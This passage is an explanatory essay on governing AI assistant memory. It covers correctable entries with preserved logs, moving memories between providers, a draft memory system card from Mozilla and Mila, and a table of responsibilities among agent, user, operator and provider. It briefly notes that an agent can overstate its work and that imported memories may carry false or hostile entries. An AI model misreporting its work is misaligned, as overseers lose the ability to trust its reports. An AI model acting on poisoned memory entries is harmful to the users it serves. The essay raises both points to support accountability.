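An assistant's owner should be able to correct its memory without changing the record of what happened. If the assistant has wrongly recorded that she likes short reports, she should be able to change the entry immediately, but the log should still show the old one, because it may explain why last month's report left something out.

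Users may also want to move their memories to another provider. Frazier and Joseph compare switching without them to changing jobs and leaving behind an assistant who has spent years learning your habits. If a new agent has to start from nothing, the user has a strong reason to stay with the old provider even if its service gets worse. Frazier and Joseph expect some companies to resist transfers by claiming that conclusions drawn from a user's data belong to the company, or that transfers are insecure.

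Providers have little technical reason to prevent transfers of plain-text memories. In Peng's tests, models could answer questions from memories that other models had written. Security is a stronger reason, because an imported memory could contain false or hostile entries. A useful export would therefore include the source and date of each entry, so the new provider could treat an unconfirmed email differently from the owner's instructions.

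Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, have drafted a standard document to help people compare memory systems. Mozilla's *Memory should be sovereign, and measurable* explains that the Agent Memory System Card describes how a system works, its limitations and the evidence for its performance. It begins with an overview of six matters:

- how well the system performs in its intended use
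- whether it keeps information from reaching the wrong people, applications or workspaces
- how users can inspect, edit and permanently delete memories
- how they can control what it remembers
- how they can export their memories
- who controls where the memories are physically stored

The card doesn't rate systems or give them an overall score, since a hospital and a student would weigh the six headings differently. Mozilla published the template with a fictional example and invited comments for three weeks, so there is no evidence yet that it helps anyone choose. A provider could also describe its own system too favorably, much as an agent can overstate its work. Mozilla has released an open-source testing framework, HEAMS, which would let other people check some of the claims. The headings don't cover whether a user can find out who wrote a memory entry and when, which matters in a dispute.

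### Who can answer for what

The agent, user, operator and provider each have different access to the memory. The table describes a typical hosted agent, though contracts, settings and local law can change the details.

| Who | What they can see | What they can change | What they can be held responsible for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Text in its context and anything its tools can open | Notes it has permission to edit | Nothing in law, though others can restrict, correct or replace it |
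| User | Whatever the product displays, which may be less than the agent can retrieve | Visible entries and some settings | Instructions and approvals they gave |
| Operator | Its own stores and logs, plus whatever the provider makes available | Entries, permissions, retention periods and rules | How it set up the agent and what the agent did for its clients |
| Provider | Potentially everything it hosts, depending on encryption and contract | The model, the memory software and its default settings | Faults in its product, as far as contracts and the law allow |

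Calling an agent "accountable" for its memory can be misleading, because the agent can explain a mistake or help fix it but can't compensate a supplier who didn't get paid. If the agent's notes are the only record, the company has to answer for the mistake using an account written by the agent, which can't be held liable.

An employee who approves a payment may be held responsible for it, even if the assistant based its request on an old memory entry that the employee couldn't see. An approval request should show the entry behind it, along with the entry's source and date. The log should record what was on the screen when the employee approved the request.

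The provider can change how memory works for all its customers at once. After an update, an agent might retrieve different entries or start saving more about its users, even if its operator changed nothing. Operators need notice of updates and a chance to rerun their held-back tests before relying on the new version.

In a small company, one person may have several of these roles. The owner is both the operator and a user, so nobody inside the company can easily check her. It therefore helps to have an accountant hold the hashes.

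The table also leaves out people who are recorded in the memory but never use the agent. Jürgen Weiß, the former client, can't open its settings and may not know it exists. If the assistant has wrongly recorded him as a late payer, his only practical option is to ask the company what it holds about him. The company must then find the entry before it can correct it, and it can show him the correction only if the software recorded the change.
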